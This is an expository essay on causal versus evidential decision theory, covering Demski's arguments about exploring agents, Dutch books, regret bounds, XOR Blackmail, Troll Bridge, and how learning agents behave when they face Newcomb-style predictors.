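The exploring buyer is evidence against CDT only if CDT is a standard for agents that do not follow it, or at least for the intentions of agents that sometimes act at random. The original buyer is evidence against CDT without that premise, because he follows the orthodox version exactly, never acts at random and still loses 25 cents on average. Schwarz's version of CDT does not recommend his purchase, but it cannot recommend declining either.

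Spencer's argument applies only to agents who know that they follow CDT. Ahmed's Insurance and Gallow's swap also lead CDT's followers to losses, though a defender can attribute those losses to a conflict between earlier and later choices. Another case that leads them to losses is a Dutch book based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and forgets any earlier waking. Philosophers dispute whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of one half or one third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* constructs a Dutch book against followers of CDT who answer one third. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed one against those who answer one half, so the two together threaten CDT whichever answer is right.

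A defender of CDT who refuses to advise exploring agents can therefore dismiss Demski's example but not the Adversarial Offer. If CDT must advise exploring agents, the Adversarial Offer is better evidence that its advice can be bad than Demski's bet is, because the loss remains when CDT evaluates only what the agent can choose. But the buyer loses because the seller can predict what he intends, and the buyer would lose slightly more if he never explored.

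## Judge the advice by what agents learn over many choices

An agent that explores usually expects to face similar choices again. If the buyer in the Adversarial Offer opened a hundred of the seller's boxes, he would find about 75 of them empty. It would seem odd if he still gave the next one an even chance of containing $3. Demski thinks this kind of objection is close to the real case against CDT. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he writes that it makes no sense to demand good causal expectations from an agent in a single unfamiliar situation. But if events keep differing predictably from those expectations, the agent should eventually correct them.

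### Allowing some losses

Agents with limited computing power cannot avoid every sure loss. Such an agent may give inconsistent probabilities to two mathematical statements because it has not yet noticed that they are equivalent. A bookmaker who spots the inconsistency can offer the agent bets that together guarantee it a loss.

Demski therefore proposes a weaker standard. An agent may lose some money to bookmakers, but a bookmaker with limited computing power should not be able to win an unlimited amount from it. Learning theorists use a similar standard called a regret bound, which limits an agent's total losses instead of forbidding any loss.

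He takes this standard from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on the statements. A program can profit for a while from a kind of bet the market overprices, but not forever, because the price eventually falls.

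Under this standard, it matters how often an agent does an act. Suppose cdt(a) and edt(a) always differ by $100, and the agent chooses its act and the sale of Demski's bet together, so that it loses money every time. The bookmaker's sure profit in each round is at most half of P(a) × $100. Over many rounds, the most he can win is:

| Probability of a in successive rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
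|---|---|---|
| 1/100 every time | $500 | $500,000 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | $324 | $670 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | $32 | $32 |

In the first two rows, the total grows without limit, although very slowly in the second. In the last row, it never passes about $32, so the agent could meet the weaker standard without ever closing the gap. That agent expects to do *a* less than once in its life.

### The convergence conjecture

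Demski conjectures that an act's causal expectation should converge to its evidential expectation if the act's probability stays above some fixed minimum and the choices form a sequence that a bookmaker can compute efficiently. He suspects that the same holds for acts whose probability shrinks towards zero, as long as the probabilities still sum to infinity. He has not proved either version.

Demski illustrates the idea with an unfair guessing game. The agent picks heads or tails, and its opponent, who sees the pick first, always makes it lose. The agent gets 0 every time, but its causal expectation for each pick is 1/2, so it would keep playing even if it could earn 1/4 by declining. The researcher Sam Eisenstat calls such environments unfair, because no pick can win. Demski instead blames the agent's expectations, which anyone watching could correct.

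Ordinary CDT handles the problem as described, because the agent's pick causes the opponent's response and so CDT values both picks at 0. Demski uses "CDT" more broadly, for any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent did them, however the theory interprets "would". The problem challenges ordinary CDT only if the opponent predicts the pick instead of seeing it. CDT then values at least one pick at 1/2 or more, and a causal decision theorist can defend that value no matter how many rounds she loses, because the other pick would have won.

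*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a formal standard for agents that face decisions repeatedly. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. In the guessing game, a hypothesis that promises 1/2 for playing would fail these tests, while one that promises 1/4 for declining would pass. But the tests compare promises only with the rewards that follow the agent's actual choices, so they cannot check the kind of claim the causal decision theorist relies on, about what a different choice would have earned.

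### When an experiment is worth its cost

If an agent avoids an act, the act becomes too rare to test. Demski argues that a large gap between the two expectations is a reason to try the act, because the agent could learn something that improves its later choices.

Suppose an agent's usual act earns $10 each time. It thinks act a probably earns $5, but gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that a earns $12. If one trial would settle the matter, the average cost of the trial is:

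0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.30

If the hypothesis is true, the agent will gain $2 in every later round. The trial is therefore worth 20 cents for each round that remains, and the agent should make it if at least 22 rounds remain.

An agent that cares only about the next few rounds should not run the trial, so its causal and evidential expectations may differ forever. Demski accepts this, and adds that such an agent has little evidence for its evidential expectations anyway.

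The argument also fails if the act might do irreversible harm. Suppose there is a 3% chance that trying a would end the agent's income for good. That risk costs the agent an average of 30 cents per remaining round, more than the 20 cents it could gain, so a longer future now makes the trial less attractive.

Demski gives the example of red doors that might conceal monsters who would destroy the universe. An agent can find out only by opening one. An agent that opens a red door by random exploration on 1% of its choices has a 63% chance of having opened one after 100 choices, and a 99% chance after 500. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he therefore prefers agents that explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. He expects that proving such agents learn enough would require assuming they believe their environment is free of traps.

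Formal learning theory supports both exceptions. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) argues that traps are what make it difficult for agents to learn by acting. It proves that a single policy can do as well as possible across a wide range of environments if, roughly, agents can recover from their mistakes in those environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent can learn the correct value of the acts it performs without learning the value of those it avoids.

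Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested how much it costs to guard against traps. Each run had two levers, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a chance of costing the agent 1,000. A Bayesian agent started with a probability that its world was risky and updated it as it learned. An infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and judged each lever by the worse of the two possibilities. Regret is how far an agent fell short of one that knew which world it was in:

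| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did well in risky worlds without needing an accurate starting probability. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled 99 pulls of the worse lever, and an agent this cautious may never learn what the better lever is worth.

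### What repeated trials leave open

Even without traps, experience may not change a causal decision theorist's mind. The exploring agent discussed earlier intends to take both boxes but takes one box 1% of the time, and its predictor foresees the exploration draw. In 10,000 rounds, the agent finds the million about 100 times, always when it takes one box.

A causal decision theorist expects these results. She also believes that if the agent had one-boxed in any of the other 9,900 rounds, it would have found nothing, because the box was already empty. Averaging over all 10,000 rounds gives her value of $10,000 for one-boxing. Nobody can check her claim by running more trials, because the agent does only one act in each round. Demski acknowledges in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that experiments alone cannot distinguish between hypotheses of this kind.

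He answers that an agent has to learn from experience what its acts cause. Whenever the random draw selects one-boxing, the million is in the box, so an agent that knew only the results of its experiments would conclude that one-boxing puts it there. This is a good argument about an agent that doesn't know at first how the boxes work, but it is weaker for the agent in Newcomb's problem, which already knows that the predictor filled the boxes before the choice.

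### Four conditions for agreement

In 2017, Demski proved that CDT and EDT agree about an exploring agent's acts under four conditions:

- Both theories use the same causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a set of probabilities that fits the arrows.
- The agent explores, so that every act has at least some minimum probability.
- The agent knows its own mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will do each act.
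- Nothing causes the act directly except the decision to use that strategy.

The proof compares how the two theories evaluate an act. CDT removes the arrows that lead into the act, so that it is no longer evidence about its causes, while EDT leaves them in place. Here the only such arrow comes from the decision, which the agent already knows. Learning which act the draw selected therefore gives the agent no new information about anything the act does not cause, and removing the arrow makes no difference. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning, except that the agent there knows its craving rather than its strategy.

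In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that knows only the probability of each act meets these conditions, so the two theories agree on the value of each act. If the predictor can foresee the draw, the draw affects both the act and the contents of the boxes, so the decision is no longer the act's only cause.

Demski considers this last requirement the least secure. He initially thought it unfair to test an agent in an environment that violates it, because the agent's experiments could not separate its acts from things they do not cause. A commenter objected that two copies of a deterministic program could be far apart and have the same information. Each copy's act would then be perfect evidence of the other's, but the two acts could not cause each other. Demski replied that he meant a logical kind of causation, in which an agent controls what its exact copy does. Most causal decision theorists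 would not accept that as causation.

### XOR Blackmail

The blackmail problem described earlier convinced Demski that a fair environment could break the requirement too. The blackmailer writes only if a disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. With the same 1% chances of a disaster and of paying by accident, 10,000 cases divide as follows:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
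| Disaster | 1 (no letter) | 99 (letter) |
| No disaster | 99 (letter) | 9,801 (no letter) |

Before any letter arrives, the draw is unrelated to the disaster, which is 1% likely whether or not the agent would pay. The letter connects them by ruling out two of their four combinations.

To represent this as a causal network, Demski separates the payment from what the agent would do if it saw the letter. That fact and the disaster determine whether the blackmailer sends the letter, and the same fact and the letter determine whether the agent pays. The payment therefore has causes besides the decision to use a particular strategy, and the blackmailer has already responded to one of them.

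After a letter arrives, the chance of disaster is one half, and CDT holds it fixed:

cdt(pay) = −0.5 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = −501,000

By contrast, edt(pay) is −1,000. More exploration would not change this, because an agent that receives the letter and pays is always safe. But in 10,000 cases, an agent that always pays suffers the same 100 disasters as one that always refuses, and also pays $1,000 in each of the other 9,900. On average, it is $990 worse off per case.

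Demski thought CDT was right to refuse, although he could not explain how an agent would learn the relevant causal facts if experiments did not reveal them. He later thought the problem required updateless reasoning, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it received the letter. Refusing is better by that standard. The case also shows a limit of his conjecture. Without exploration, an agent that follows CDT never pays and one that follows EDT always does, so neither gathers evidence about the other act.

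A perfect predictor can also prevent an act even when the agent explores. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, by Demski, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the large box is full only if the agent would leave the small one behind on seeing it full. An agent that sees the large box full therefore never takes both, even by accident. Its estimate of what would happen if it took both can be anything, and Demski shows that its starting beliefs could lead it to adopt either policy.

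### Troll Bridge

Demski keeps CDT even though EDT may seem simpler if causal and evidential expectations ought to agree. The main reason is *Troll Bridge*, a problem based on results by Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

In one version, the agent follows EDT but also has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent is certain of anything it can prove, and it can reason as follows:

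1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Staying is worth 0, so an agent that knew this and crossed anyway could only have done so because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to −10.

The agent has shown that if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this can also prove that crossing leads to −10. The agent proves this and so doesn't cross. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, although an agent that crossed because crossing looked worthwhile would be safe.

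Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem. EDT treats crossing as evidence that something has gone wrong with the agent. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses only after proving that it is consistent must be inconsistent. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a mad person would make it.

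A CDT agent can avoid the proof. Suppose its causal expectation for crossing is 10, and a proof about what crossing leads to need not change that expectation. The agent might then cross because crossing looks best, so step 2 fails and the agent never concludes that crossing leads to −10. Its evidential expectation for crossing can therefore also be 10. The agent gets across, and because the two expectations match, a bookmaker can't exploit it. The expectations would differ only under the supposition in step 1, which turns out to be false.

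This is why Demski prefers CDT to EDT, provided that CDT's expectations match the evidential ones. But he has not yet constructed a theory that makes them match in this way. Such a theory would also be of little use to most causal decision theorists, because it would recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the act itself.

Exploration may not solve the problem, because the troll may also count randomness as a bad reason for crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* describes a version in which a deliberate crossing is worth 1, a random crossing is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.5. Suppose a simple learner explores 2% of the time, half of it by crossing. If it intends to stay, every crossing it makes is random, so it values crossing at 0 and keeps staying. If it intends to cross, 98 of every 99 crossings are deliberate, so it values crossing at about 0.99 and keeps crossing.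 Its first estimates can therefore determine whether it always intends to stay or always intends to cross.

Demski thinks an agent that also reasons about logic fares worse. It might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls his proof for agents based on logical induction "rather sketchy" and suggests these agents might be able to cross.

### How learners behave when they face predictors

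Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large class of learning agents can settle only on ratifiable policies. These agents estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such an agent settled on a policy under which some other act would do better, and it kept exploring, it would eventually learn this and change its policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box is full with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. A full box contains 10, and two-boxing always pays 5 more than one-boxing:

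value of one-boxing = 10p

value of two-boxing = 10p + 5

average reward of the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Two-boxing has the higher value whatever p is, so an agent that settles on a policy must end up always two-boxing, for an average reward of 5. If it always one-boxed, it would earn 10.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but an epsilon-greedy agent always favours one city. The researchers also simulated agents that choose acts with higher estimates more often and gradually sharpen this preference. They used a version of the problem in which the best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs at each of many sharpening speeds, the agents reliably found this policy if the sharpening was slow enough. In a game of rock-paper-scissors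 where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, the opponent copied the agent's probabilities. Five epsilon-greedy agents with an epsilon of 0.01 kept switching between moves, at longer and longer intervals.

A learner behaves differently if the predictor foresees its act and not just the probability of each act. In the original Newcomb's problem, the exploring agent would find that one-boxing pays far more and switch to it. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested a Sarsa agent with an epsilon of 0.1 on a version of Newcomb's problem and found that it learned to maximise expected utility. The paper suggests combining such agents with techniques from CDT if the designer doesn't want this behaviour.

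Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses between policies instead of acts. In their Newcomb's problem, the open box contains $1 and the closed box contains $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability:

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

When the predictor's accuracy is 0.75, always one-boxing earns an average of $7.50 and always two-boxing earns $3.50. One-boxing is the better policy whenever the accuracy is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every simulated accuracy.

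However, the researchers gave this agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It one-boxed because it compared policies, accounting for how the predictor responds to them. The experiment shows that such an agent can be built and earns more than a two-boxer would, but not that experience would lead an agent to one-box.

### Why behaviour does not settle the advice

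Different learning procedures give different answers to the same problem. An agent that learns the value of acts can settle only on two-boxing when the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned the value of whole policies and converged on the policy with the highest evidential expectation, which here is one-boxing. If the rational choice were whatever an agent learns to do, it would depend on which kind of learner an engineer had built.

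Both sides can also use the 2021 theorem. Two-boxers can point out that learning leads agents to ratifiable policies, which some versions of CDT require, and one-boxers can reply that learning halves the agents' income. The two sides already disagreed about which of these matters more.

Repetition can change the problem as well. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. One-boxing today then costs $1,000 but causes the next closed box to contain a million, so CDT recommends one-boxing in every round except the last. Similarly, if human drivers learn that a driverless car always gives way, they will cut in front of it more often, and CDT counts this against giving way today. An agent that does well by one-boxing when the problem repeats like this may be following CDT's advice.

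The disagreement remains if today's choice has no effect on later predictions. If the predictor can foresee an exploring agent's random draw, the agent will learn that one-boxing pays, start intending to one-box, and find the million 99% of the time instead of 1%. A causal decision theorist can predict this rise in income, but she will still hold that in each round, given what was already in the boxes, the agent would have made $980 more on average by intending to take both.
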